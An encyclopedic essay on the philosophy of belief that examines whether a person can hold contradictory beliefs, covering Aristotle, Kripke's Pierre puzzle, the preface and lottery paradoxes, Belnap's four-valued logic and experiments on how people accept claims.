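# Realist and instrumentalist accounts of belief, and whether an agent can hold contradictory beliefs

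## What a belief ascription says, and how beliefs can conflict

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has when she regards something as true. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines it in nearly those words, and the definition covers both the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey and the belief that God exists. It is usually easy to say what someone believes, but it is harder when her words and actions suggest opposite beliefs. If Joan sincerely says that the old bridge near her house is safe, but always drives the long way round to avoid it, does she believe that it is safe, that it is unsafe, or both?

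Whether an agent can hold contradictory beliefs depends on what statements about beliefs are for. Realists hold that such statements, when true, report states or properties that people have whether or not anyone describes them. Instrumentalists hold that the statements are tools for predicting behaviour and need not describe anything inside the person. The two sides can agree about everything a person says and does and still disagree about whether there is a further fact about what that person believes.

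### Propositions, ascriptions and credences

Philosophers call what a person believes a proposition, which is true or false and is distinct from the sentence that expresses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition because they mean the same thing. The letter p stands for any proposition and not-p for its negation. People can take different attitudes to the same p. Joan may believe that the bridge will hold, while her husband only hopes so and an engineer doubts it.

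A belief ascription is a statement that some agent believes some proposition, for example "Joan believes that the bridge is safe". That statement can be true while Joan is asleep. An adult believes a vast number of things but has only a few in mind at any moment.

Belief in this sense is a yes-or-no matter, while confidence comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means certainty that p is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means considering the two equally likely. Credences are usually defined in terms of betting. Joan's credence in p is the most she would pay (on some versions, the most she should be willing to pay) for a ticket worth $1 if p is true and nothing if it is false. If she thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed, she will pay up to $0.75 for a ticket that returns $1 if it is open.

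A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that belief is not just high credence. The holder of one ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the question as open. She may also believe outright that her son is at school, with a credence well below 0.9999. If her attitudes are reasonable, belief cannot be defined as credence above a single cut-off.

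### What makes an ascription true, and what counts as evidence for it

The question of what makes it true that Joan believes the bridge is safe is different from the question of what would justify someone in saying that she believes it. Nearly everyone accepts that acting as though p were true is good evidence of believing p. The dispute is over whether being disposed to act that way amounts to believing p or is only an outward sign of it.

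Representationalists say that a belief is a stored inner representation that plays a certain causal role. The ascription "Joan believes the bridge is safe" is true if she has a representation with that content, ready for use when she reasons or plans a journey. Dispositionalists say that to believe p is to be disposed to act, and on some versions also to think and feel, in the ways typical of someone who believes p. They treat whatever is stored as incidental.

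Interpretationists hold that Joan has the beliefs that the best rationalising interpretation of her behaviour assigns to her. This view can be realist or instrumentalist. Instrumentalists in general judge a belief ascription by its usefulness and deny that it requires any robust fact about what she really believes. Fictionalists also consider talk of beliefs useful and play down or deny the reality of beliefs, but they compare the practice to storytelling, whereas instrumentalists compare it to building a predictive model. Eliminativists go further and say that there are no beliefs. They think that everyday psychology is a false theory and that a mature science of the mind will drop belief as chemistry dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once thought to release.

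Philosophers also disagree about what counts as evidence that someone holds a belief. Saul Kripke proposed a "disquotational principle", which says that a normal English speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p" believes that p. By that rule, Joan believes the bridge is safe even though she takes detours to avoid it. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that sincere endorsement is not enough, and that someone who fully believes a thing must also live accordingly. On this view, Joan's detours count against ascribing the belief to her.

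Schwitzgebel's earlier paper *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a case much like Joan's. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he still drives toward it the next two mornings. According to *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Ben's reflective behaviour indicates a belief that the bridge is closed, while his unreflective behaviour indicates a belief that it is open. Schwitzgebel finds that other philosophers take four views of such people, namely that they believe what they say, that they believe what their conduct suggests, that they shift between the two, or that they believe both. He himself thinks they are in between believing and not believing, so a careful speaker would describe in detail what they are disposed to do instead of ascribing or denying the belief. Only the view that they believe both implies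 that Joan or Ben has contradictory beliefs.

Another possibility is that nothing in Joan's case conflicts. Suppose the detour would be a loss of 1 unit to her, a collapse would be a loss of 1,000, and her credence that the bridge is safe is 0.99. Crossing then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so the detour is the better choice. She can sincerely call the bridge safe and sensibly avoid it. The philosopher Michael Bratman made the related point that a person may believe a ladder is stable and still check it before climbing, because so much depends on it. We therefore need to know what a person wants and stands to lose before we can conclude from her conduct that she believes not-p.

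### Five kinds of conflict

Even if the evidence is good and the beliefs do conflict, "contradiction" can mean five different things. Below, B(p) means "the agent believes p".

An agent holds contradictory beliefs when it believes that p and also believes that not-p at the same time, written B(p) and B(not-p). For example, a man believes that a meeting is on Tuesday because his diary says so. He also believes that it is not on Tuesday because a colleague told him so, and he has never considered the two beliefs together.

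Each of the five kinds of conflict must occur at one time. If Joan thought the bridge safe on Monday, read an inspection report on Tuesday and thought it unsafe from then on, she changed her mind and had no such conflict. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends a similar explanation of people whose actions belie their words, on which their degrees of belief may be highly sensitive to context. At the kitchen table Joan would be confident that the bridge is safe, and at the turn-off she would be much less so. Schwitzgebel objects that a person can sincerely judge one thing and react the other way in a single moment. Joan might assure her passenger that the bridge is safe while turning the wheel to avoid it. If that happens, shifting degrees of belief cannot explain every case, although they may still be the right explanation for many people.

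To believe a contradiction is to believe a single proposition of the form "p and not-p", written B(p and not-p). Clear examples are rare. Someone who says that a bridge is both safe and not safe usually means that it is safe for cars but not for lorries, which is not a contradiction. The best candidates are dialetheists, philosophers such as Graham Priest who hold that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist may say, and literally mean, that the sentence "this sentence is not true" is both true and not true.

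Having contradictory beliefs is not yet believing a contradiction. The man with the diary would reject "the meeting is on Tuesday and it is not on Tuesday" the moment he heard it. To get from his two beliefs to the single one takes a further principle, agglomeration: whoever believes p and believes q also believes the conjunction "p and q". Put not-p in place of q, and B(p) together with B(not-p) yields B(p and not-p). Philosophers disagree about whether the principle holds, and without it the step fails. (The way back needs a different principle, that whoever believes a conjunction believes each of its parts.)

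A contradictory description affirms and denies the same ascription: B(p) and not-B(p). Kripke's best-known example leads to such a description. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears about a lovely city called "Londres" and assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating, and assents to "London is not pretty". He never realises that the two names refer to the same city. Applying the disquotational principle in French and then translating, we conclude that Pierre believes that London is pretty. But he does not assent to the English sentence "London is pretty", and the handout *Kripke's puzzle about belief* sets out the step from this to the conclusion that he does not believe that London is pretty. The same ascription is then both true and false of him. The contradiction arises because the argument treats sincere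 assent in one language as proof that he has the belief and missing assent in another as proof that he lacks it, when each is only evidence.

Describing someone as having contradictory beliefs is not itself contradictory, because believing not-p is different from failing to believe p. Someone who has never heard of the bridge believes neither that it is safe nor that it is unsafe. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, defends this distinction against philosophers who conflate the two. A contradiction follows if we add a premise of exclusion, that whoever believes not-p does not believe p. B(not-p) then implies not-B(p), which contradicts B(p). Aristotle relied on such a premise, since he took opposed opinions to be contrary properties that one mind cannot have at once. Schwitzgebel accepts a version of it because he thinks nobody's dispositions can closely match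 both the profile of someone who believes p and the profile of someone who believes not-p. Anyone who accepts exclusion has to give up one of the two ascriptions to Joan or call her an in-between case.

A set of beliefs is inconsistent if its members cannot all be true or, as Lewis (1981) puts it in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, if there is no possible world where they all hold. A contradictory pair is the smallest obvious example, but a larger set can be inconsistent even if no two of its members contradict each other. Tarnowski draws an extreme case from Cotard's delusion, in which patients believe that they are dead or do not exist. One patient told his doctor that he was dead. When the doctor asked whether a dead man could speak, the patient understood that his words defied logic but could not change his thinking. Tarnowski ascribes to such patients the beliefs that they speak,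 that they are dead and that the dead cannot speak, any two of which could be true together, but not all three.

Tarnowski calls the patient's beliefs contradictory, but the patient has a contradictory pair only if he also concludes that he cannot speak. The case is also open to doubt, since he may mean something unusual by "dead", and some philosophers deny that delusions are beliefs. An ordinary example is someone who believes that a bridge passed its inspection, that every bridge that passes is safe, and that this bridge is not safe.

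Incoherent credences break the rules of probability. One rule is that the credences in p and in not-p must add up to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p has a total of 1.3. If she bets according to her credences, she will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if p is true and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if p is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends 1.30 to receive 1 and loses 0.30 whether or not p is true.

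Another rule is that a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the 1981 Wimbledon final, and to rank four outcomes from most to least likely. "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" had an average rank of 2.2, ahead of "Borg will lose the first set" at 2.7, although the first cannot happen without the second. Tarnowski cites the result as evidence that people hold contradictory beliefs, but it is better evidence of incoherent confidence. Nobody in the experiment had to believe outright both that Borg would lose the first set and that he would not, and as the lottery case suggests, there is no agreed rule for inferring beliefs from credences.

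### Incoherent descriptions and incoherent believers

A contradictory description differs from the other four conflicts because the fault lies with the describer. A careless editor might let a newspaper print on one page that the bridge was open and on another that it was not open. But no newspaper could both print that the bridge was open and not print that it was open. Likewise, no confusion on Joan's part could make it true that she both believes p and does not believe p. Anyone who reaches that description has used a false premise or a faulty rule for ascribing beliefs.

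The remaining four descriptions are consistent. If one of them is true of somebody, any fault is that person's, though a dialetheist will deny that believing a contradiction is always a fault. Whether anyone is actually in each of these states is a question about minds, which the form of the description doesn't settle.

Pierre's case shows how easily a describer can attribute a fault to the wrong person. Even without the step that produced an outright contradiction, it seems right to say that he believes that London is pretty and that he believes that London is not pretty. Yet he could be an excellent logician who is only missing a geographical fact. Lewis argues that Pierre's beliefs are consistent by describing a possible world where all of them are true. In that world, Bristol has been made beautiful and renamed, so that the French call it "Londres", while London has decayed into slums.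 Pierre would not be surprised to learn that he lived in such a world. Lewis concludes that the words after "believes that" do not always express the proposition the person believes, though he offers no account of what they do express. He also concedes that his argument concerns beliefs as states in the head. If what Pierre believes depends partly on which city his words are about, his beliefs may be contradictory after all, but then there is no reason to expect him to discover this by logic alone.

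The division between describer and believer is easiest to draw for a realist. Tarnowski distinguishes two readings of the claim that contradictory beliefs are impossible. On the descriptive reading, it is a claim about minds, like the claim that it cannot be day and night at once, while on the normative reading it is a rule against ascribing a contradictory pair of beliefs. A realist can accept the rule as good practice and still wonder whether Joan is an exception. An instrumentalist who thinks the theory of belief forbids such ascriptions has nothing left to wonder about, because on this view there are no facts about Joan's beliefs beyond the ascriptions the theory allows.

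## Arguments over whether a contradiction can be believed

In *Metaphysics*, book Gamma, Aristotle holds that nobody can believe the same thing to be and not to be, and he tries to prove it. Heraclitus seemed to be a counterexample, since some people took him to have said that the same thing is and is not. Aristotle replies that a man does not necessarily believe what he says.

### Aristotle's proof

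Aristotle's main principle of non-contradiction is about things: at any one moment, nothing can have an attribute and also lack it in the same respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction*, he thinks that nobody can deduce this principle from anything firmer, because every argument already relies on it. He does offer a proof of the claim about belief, and he gets it from the principle about things by treating a belief as an attribute of the believer. Wedin (2004), in *Aristotle on the Firmness of the Principle of Non-Contradiction*, reconstructs the proof premise by premise. In outline it runs like this:

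1. Nothing can have an attribute and lack it at the same time.
2. Whatever has the contrary of an attribute lacks that attribute. So nothing can have two contrary attributes at the same time.
3. Someone who believes that Simmias is short has an attribute, that of believing Simmias to be short.
4. Believing that Simmias is not short is contrary to believing that he is short.
5. Anyone who believed both would have contrary attributes at the same time, so nobody can believe both.

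The proof is meant to rule out holding a pair of beliefs, such as that Simmias is short and that he is not short. If whoever believes a conjunction believes each of its parts, it also rules out the single belief that Simmias is both short and not short, because anyone who held that belief would hold the pair. But the proof covers only particular contradictions. Wedin points out that it does not strictly follow that nobody can doubt the general principle. Someone might be unable to believe that Simmias, or anything else she can name, is both short and not short, and still believe that there could be an exception somewhere.

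The weak point is the premise that the two beliefs are contrary. The Polish logician Jan Lukasiewicz (1971), in *On the Principle of Contradiction in Aristotle*, which first appeared in German in 1910, argues that Aristotle never establishes this premise. For Aristotle, contraries are the attributes that lie farthest apart in a series, as black and white do among the shades of grey. To arrange beliefs in such a series, Aristotle ranks them by how true or false they are. Lukasiewicz objects that truth and falsity do not come in degrees.

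He also accuses Aristotle of examining propositions instead of minds. Aristotle writes, for example, that whoever believes the good to be bad must also believe that the good is not good. Perhaps "the good is bad" does entail "the good is not good", but a person who believes the first may never think it through and arrive at the second. Similarly, logic does not prevent one person from believing two propositions that cannot both be true.

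The Stanford Encyclopedia's diagnosis is that Aristotle confuses believing not-p with not believing p.

Graham Priest, the best-known dialetheist, objects that the proof begs the question, since people who claim to believe contradictions will not grant that believing p and believing not-p are contrary. Wedin replies that they could grant it, because the dispute is over whether anyone can have both beliefs. This reply is hard to accept because, on Wedin's own account, a person can lack both of two contrary beliefs but cannot have both, so anyone who grants the premise has already granted the conclusion.

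### A law about minds or a norm

If logic cannot establish that nobody has contradictory beliefs, the claim has to rest on observation, and Lukasiewicz thought that nobody had made the observations. He quotes the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who asked whether anyone had investigated people confused by fallacies, the insane, or patients delirious with fever, and whether the claim holds for animals. Lukasiewicz adds that some philosophers, such as Hegel, have knowingly asserted contradictions. Aristotle could answer, as he did about Heraclitus, that Hegel did not believe his own words. But Lukasiewicz argues that a general law becomes less probable each time we rescue it with an extra assumption of this kind.

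Some philosophers defend a weaker claim, that nobody can believe two things while knowing they are inconsistent. The logician Wilfrid Hodges held this view, and W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian wrote that one cannot believe a thing if one sees that it is impossible. Tarnowski suggests they assumed that the mind's function is to form true beliefs, so that anyone who believes p and then learns that p is false will drop the belief. He objects that this argument is circular. Learning that p is false involves coming to believe not-p, so the assumption already includes the claim that nobody who comes to believe not-p in this way still believes p.

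The principle is more plausible as a norm, which could apply either to believers or to the people who describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests reading Aristotle's claim as being about what it is rational to believe. On that reading, Joan may well believe both that the bridge is safe and that it is not, and the principle implies only that she ought not to. Tarnowski instead reads the principle as a rule for whoever describes Joan.

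For a realist, evidence about delirious patients might refute the descriptive claim. An instrumentalist can defend only the rule for describers, by showing that descriptions that follow it are more useful. They may not always be. In the earlier example, a man's diary lists a meeting on Tuesday, but his colleague tells him there isn't one. An observer who ascribes both beliefs to him can predict that he will turn down a Tuesday lunch while looking at his diary and accept one while talking to his colleague. An instrumentalist who cares only about prediction might therefore allow contradictory pairs, and as Tarnowski notes, a realist might forbid them. Philosophers' metaphysics and their rules for ascribing beliefs are linked by custom rather than logic.

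Lukasiewicz ended with a practical defence of the principle that contradictory statements are never true together. He did not think anyone could prove it, but he called it our only weapon against error and falsehood. Without it, a man falsely accused of murder might prove that he had not committed it, and his accusers could accept the proof and still maintain that he had.

### The preface and the lottery

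Inconsistent beliefs can come from carelessness, illness or delirium, but *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) presents a puzzle in which careful thought seems to lead to them. An author believes every statement in her book, since she would have left out any she didn't believe. But she has written similar books before and later found errors in all of them, so she writes in the preface that at least one statement in this book is false.

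If the book makes 100 probabilistically independent claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the probability of at least one error is about 0.63. That may seem too low for outright belief, but the probability of an error rises as the book gets longer. With 500 claims, the probability that all are true falls below 0.01, and the author should be slightly more confident that the book contains an error than that any single claim in it is true.

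If the shorter book's author believes the preface because of her record, she has 101 beliefs that cannot all be true. The set is inconsistent, but no two of the beliefs contradict each other, and any 100 of them could be true together. A contradictory pair appears if we apply agglomeration, here the principle that if it is reasonable to believe p and reasonable to believe q, it is reasonable to believe "p and q". She joins the first claim to the second, then the result to the third, and so on until she believes that everything in the book is true. The preface commits her to believing that not everything in the book is true. Applying agglomeration once more gives her a belief of the form "p and not-p".

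Each added claim lowers the joint probability only slightly. The first two claims have a joint probability of 0.98, and the first ten have a joint probability of 0.90. By the sixty-ninth claim, however, the conjunction is more likely false than true.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, has the same structure. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is high enough for reasonable belief, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. By agglomeration, it is then reasonable to believe that all 1,000 will lose, which is certainly false. Raising the required probability to 0.9999 does not help, because a lottery with 10,000 tickets produces the same result.

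In both cases we have to give up the claim that it is reasonable to hold the separate beliefs, the claim that it is never reasonable to believe a contradiction, or agglomeration. Kyburg gave up agglomeration. In the lottery there is another way out, because a ticket holder can be almost sure that she will lose and still regard the question as open. This is less convincing for the author, who has checked her claims and asserts them in print. If a one per cent chance of error meant that she could not reasonably believe them, she could reasonably believe very little.

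One reason to keep agglomeration is that we seem to need it whenever we reason from several premises. Suppose a detective believes that the thief had a key, that only Ann, Bob and Carl had keys, and that Ann and Bob were abroad. To conclude that Carl is the thief, she must take the three beliefs together. If she has no right to believe their conjunction, she seems to have no right to believe what follows from it. One possible answer is that combining a few beliefs lowers their probability only slightly. If her three beliefs are independent and each has a probability of 0.99, the probability of their conjunction is about 0.97. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, accordingly keeps conjunction as a "lossy" rule. We can rely on such a rule over a few steps, but should be wary of it over a hundred.

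Another defence is that without agglomeration we could no longer refute people by showing that their claims conflict. A witness caught in an inconsistency could reply that authors are inconsistent too. But the number of claims makes a difference. If three statements cannot all be true, at least one of them has a probability of two-thirds or less, so the witness has good reason to reconsider. If 101 statements cannot all be true, each may still have a probability of about 0.99. Makinson thinks that it can be rational to retain inconsistent beliefs and proposes criteria for when it is. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), a doctoral dissertation, takes the stricter view that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements only if she does not know that it is inconsistent. The preface paradox is an objection to this view because the author in it knows that her beliefs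 are inconsistent.

Agglomeration can also be kept if the author does not really have all 101 beliefs. If belief required certainty, for instance, agglomeration would hold without exception, since a conjunction of certainties is itself certain. But the author would then believe hardly anything in her own book. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, proposes instead to remove the inconsistency by indexing the two claims separately. In his version of the puzzle, an author thinks it highly probable that everything in the book is true and also highly probable that the book contains errors. This version certainly needs some such repair, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 when they rest on the same evidence, so they cannot both be high.

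These arguments concern what it is reasonable to believe. As a description of what people do believe, agglomeration is doubtful for the simpler reason that nobody has put together everything she believes. Donald Davidson accepted that a self-deceived person might have two contradictory beliefs so long as she kept them apart, and David Lewis found that he had once held three beliefs about the streets and railway of Princeton that could not all be true. Agglomeration can also make ascriptions of belief less useful. If we ascribe the 101 separate beliefs to the author, we can predict that she will defend each page and print a list of corrections when readers write in. If we add the belief that the whole book is correct, we will wrongly predict that she would bet a large sum on it.

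### Pierre and the rules of ascription

A person who put all his beliefs together and reasoned perfectly might still seem to contradict himself. Kripke's Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie" and also to "London is not pretty", without knowing that the two names refer to one city. Kripke stresses that Pierre could be a leading logician, and that "no amount of pure logic or semantic introspection" would reveal his mistake. Tarnowski observes that if Pierre does have contradictory beliefs, then even assuming that an agent is ideally rational is not enough to save the principle.

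Kripke has another case in which translation from French can't be blamed for the apparent contradiction, because the speaker, Peter, speaks only English. Peter hears about a pianist called Paderewski and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". He later hears about a Polish statesman called Paderewski and, since he doubts that politicians are musical, assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". The pianist and the statesman were the same man. If we take Peter's sincere assent at face value, we conclude that he believes that Paderewski had musical talent and that he believes that Paderewski had none.

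The problem can arise even without names. The philosopher Mark Richard described a man who is watching a woman through the window and talking to her on the telephone, but does not realise that she is the same person. He might sincerely say "she is in danger" of the woman he sees, yet deny "you are in danger" when he speaks into the telephone.

It is clear what the person will do in each of these cases. Pierre will recommend "Londres" to his French friends and complain about London to his neighbours. The difficulty begins when we try to report his beliefs with a single English sentence of the form "Pierre believes that London is pretty", which does not specify how he thinks of the city. Kripke offered no solution, but he thought that such cases put our ordinary practice of ascribing beliefs under extreme strain, perhaps to the point of breakdown. We can describe Pierre's situation completely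 and consistently if we avoid sentences of that form, which supports the view that the fault lies in our rules for ascribing beliefs. Pierre is also a poor counterexample to Aristotle, because a realist who thinks that a belief includes a way of thinking of its object will deny that Pierre's two beliefs are contradictory.

### People who say they believe contradictions

Dialetheists are a better test, because they understand exactly what they are asserting. Their favourite example is the sentence "this sentence is not true". If it is true, things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, things are again as it describes, so it is true. Priest concludes that it is both true and not true, and says he believes this.

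Aristotle would answer Priest as he answered Heraclitus, by saying that Priest utters the contradiction without believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related argument, in which an Aristotelian qualifies a supposed true contradiction until it is no longer a contradiction. Dialetheists reject the qualifications, and the Aristotelian replies that the unqualified statement is meaningless. Quine would have suspected dialetheists of changing the meanings of words such as "and" and "not", because he thought we should consider this possibility whenever someone adopts a logic contrary to ours.

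It is reasonable to suspect that a person who answers "yes and no" to a question about the weather is misdescribing what he believes. It is less reasonable to suspect this of Priest, who uses "not" as everyone else does when he talks about ordinary subjects, and who defends his conclusion about one unusual sentence with arguments that others can follow and try to rebut. For a realist, the claim that Priest misdescribes himself is a claim about his mind, so it needs support independent of the principle he is challenging. An instrumentalist who has adopted a rule against ascribing contradictory beliefs can deduce the same claim without looking at the evidence, but the deduction is not evidence for the rule, because it assumes the rule.

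Conduct seems to provide only limited independent evidence. Aristotle points out that people avoid walking into wells, which shows that they do not think it equally good to fall in and not to fall in. This is a fair reply to an opponent who thinks that every contradiction is true, but it does not address Priest, who thinks that only some are and does not give wells as an example.

Ruth Barcan Marcus gave a more general argument from conduct. She took belief to be a disposition to act as if some state of affairs obtained. No possible state of affairs has it both raining and not raining, so nobody can act as if one did. Tarnowski replies with an example from Wittgenstein, who asked why he should not say that he believes that 13 × 13 = 196 and act accordingly. A tiler with this belief would order 196 tiles for a floor that needs 169 and have 27 left over, so it is possible to act on an impossible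 belief. But the example does not settle the matter, because we can easily say what the tiler will do only if he has a definite wrong answer. If he believed that the floor both needed and did not need 169 tiles, we would not know how many he would order.

### Why a contradiction need not spread

Another objection to contradictory beliefs is that they would commit a person to believing everything. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, a property that logicians call explosion. For example, "the Moon is made of cheese" can be derived in a few steps from "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe".

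1. The bridge is safe.
2. The bridge is not safe.
3. Either the bridge is safe or the Moon is made of cheese. (This follows from line 1, since an "or" statement is true if one side is.)
4. The Moon is made of cheese. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, since line 2 eliminates the first side.)

Explosion looks especially serious for an instrumentalist. If we ascribe contradictory beliefs to Joan along with everything that follows from them, our description of her fits any action, so we can't use it to predict what she will do.

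The reply is that entailment is a relation between propositions, while inference is something a person does when she changes her beliefs. p and not-p together entail q, but it does not follow that somebody who believes both will come to believe q, or that she should. If Joan noticed that her beliefs entailed that the Moon is made of cheese, the sensible response would be to give up one of those beliefs. People also do not believe everything that follows from their consistent beliefs. Someone can accept the axioms of arithmetic and have no opinion about most of its theorems. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, observes that if classical logic were a set of permissions to infer, anyone with inconsistent beliefs could rationally infer anything. She concludes that classical logic does not apply to reasoning in any straightforward way.

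Johnston also thinks some inconsistencies are not worth removing. If she picks up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture and never thinks about welding again, sorting them out would waste effort. A person has to resolve other inconsistencies before deciding what to do. Even Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, never argues that someone who accepts a single contradiction must accept everything.

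A person can fail to draw the absurd conclusion, but a machine that mechanically applies the rules of classical logic might draw it. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap designed a logic for a computer that collects information from several people, each of them usually reliable, and answers questions about it. The computer marks a statement "true" if somebody reports that it is true and "false" if somebody reports that it is false. A statement therefore has one of four values, which are only true, only false, both or neither. The marks record what people have told the computer, so the value "both" does not mean that the world contains a contradiction.

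The computer works out the marks for complex statements from those for simple ones. It marks "not-p" true if p is marked false, and false if p is marked true. It marks "p and q" true if both parts are marked true, and false if at least one part is marked false. It marks "p or q" true if at least one part is marked true, and false if both parts are marked false.

Suppose that one nurse records in a hospital's computer that a patient is allergic to penicillin (p), and another records that he is not. Nobody has recorded anything about whether his blood group is AB (q).

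| Statement | Marked true? | Marked false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | both |
| not-p | yes | yes | both |
| q | no | no | neither |
| p and not-p | yes | yes | both |
| p or q | yes | no | true |

In classical logic, the two reports about the allergy would entail that the patient's blood group is AB. Belnap's scheme blocks the last step of the derivation, from "p or q" and "not-p" to q, where p is "the patient is allergic" and q is "the patient's blood group is AB". The computer has marked both premises true, but it marked "p or q" true because of the report that the patient is allergic. The contrary report does not cancel that mark, so the computer does not mark q true. If asked about the blood group, it answers that it has no information.

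The step still works where the reports about p do not conflict. If the nurses had agreed that the patient was not allergic, "p or q" could be marked true only if q was also marked true. The computer can therefore keep eliminating alternatives in the rest of its records while the disagreement about penicillin is unresolved.

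## Beliefs as stored inner representations

Belnap's computer can hold two nurses' conflicting reports because it records a separate mark in memory for each one. Representationalists think that people store beliefs in a broadly similar way, which would let someone have contradictory beliefs without being confused about logic. In the best-known version of this view, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we think in an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar, which he called the language of thought.

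### From storage to action

Philosophers usually write the sentences of this inner code in capitals, and the sentences have reusable parts. Someone who thinks TIGERS HAVE STRIPES and TIGERS ARE ORANGE uses the part TIGERS twice, which is why both thoughts are about the same animals. A token of a sentence is a particular occurrence of it. According to Fodor, a woman believes that tigers have stripes if her mind contains a token of TIGERS HAVE STRIPES that plays the role of a belief, so that she can use it as a premise when she reasons or decides what to do. A token of the same sentence could instead play the role of a hope or a desire.

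Fodor pictured these roles as boxes. A sentence in the "belief box" represents how things are, and a sentence in the "desire box" represents how the person wants them to be. The boxes stand for different uses of a sentence, so the picture is compatible with any arrangement of memory. As Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) point out in *Against dispositionalism*, it does not imply that the brain keeps all of someone's beliefs in one place.

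Take the man whose diary and colleague disagree about a meeting, and call him Tom. On Fodor's account, his conduct might come about like this:

1. On Friday Tom looks at his diary, and his memory stores THE MEETING IS ON TUESDAY.
2. On Monday morning his colleague tells him otherwise, and his memory stores THE MEETING IS NOT ON TUESDAY. Nothing reminds him of the diary, so he does not compare the two.
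3. At noon a friend telephones to suggest lunch on Tuesday. Tom opens the diary, which brings THE MEETING IS ON TUESDAY to mind. Together with his desire to attend the meeting and his belief that he can't do both, it causes him to decline.
4. An hour later the colleague suggests lunch on Tuesday. Talking to her brings THE MEETING IS NOT ON TUESDAY to mind. Together with his desire for company, it causes him to accept.

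From Monday morning on, Tom has both tokens, even while he is asleep, so he has contradictory beliefs. Rowbottom would say that Tom's confidence shifts between the two conversations, whereas a representationalist would say that Tom merely retrieves a different token in each.

On this view, agglomeration is a mental step that a person may or may not take. Tom has not taken it because he has never had the two sentences in mind together. For the same reason, he has never derived that the Moon is made of cheese.

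A mind that never got into Tom's position would be hard to design. Someone with 10,000 stored beliefs has about 50 million pairs to check, and checking pairs would still miss conflicts among three or more beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think memory has separate stores of beliefs, which would make it even easier for conflicting beliefs to persist.

### Accepting a claim before rejecting it

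Whether people store contradictory beliefs depends partly on how they acquire beliefs. Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that people accept a claim as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, people constantly pick up beliefs that conflict with what they already think, just by listening and reading.

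Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, looked for the extra step by interrupting people. They showed 35 students statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly translated from Hopi. The word "true" or "false" followed most statements, and sometimes a tone sounded just afterwards and the student had to press a button. At the end the students had to say which statements were true. In another experiment, 20 students saw smiling men and learned which smiles expressed real happiness, while tones again interrupted some trials. In the last experiment, 30 students memorised facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged sentences about it. They had read some of these sentences quickly about ten seconds earlier, with instructions to read them without judging them.

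| Experiment | Disruption | True items judged correctly | False items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | none | 55% | 55% |
| Invented words | tone | 58% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | none | 60% | 65% |
| Smiling faces | tone | 65% | 35% |
| Glarks | none | 91.6% | 83.1% |
| Glarks | earlier quick reading | 95.9% | 75.5% |

In all three experiments, the disruption made students worse at recognising false items but not true ones, as Spinoza's view predicts. Knowing beforehand that a smile was false did not help with the faces.

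The effect also influenced people's decisions. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people read crime reports with some statements labeled as false. Some readers also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. These readers recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the false statements made it look worse. Readers without the digit task recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years.

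Most of these results do not require contradictory beliefs. A student who misses the word "false" because of a tone may end up with one mistaken belief and no belief that conflicts with it. In Spinoza's model, even a person who succeeds in rejecting a claim re-marks it as false, which is a change of mind. The glark experiment comes closer, because if Spinoza was right, a student who has learned that glarks have white fur and then reads "Glarks have brown fur" would have two incompatible beliefs. Gilbert and colleagues explain the errors by two competing representations of the false sentence, one marking it true and the other false. But the errors may have occurred because the quick reading made the sentence feel familiar. Gilbert and colleagues answer that students who had already judged a false sentence did better the next time, although they had encountered it just as often. This is not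 decisive, because those students could have repeated the answer they remembered giving.

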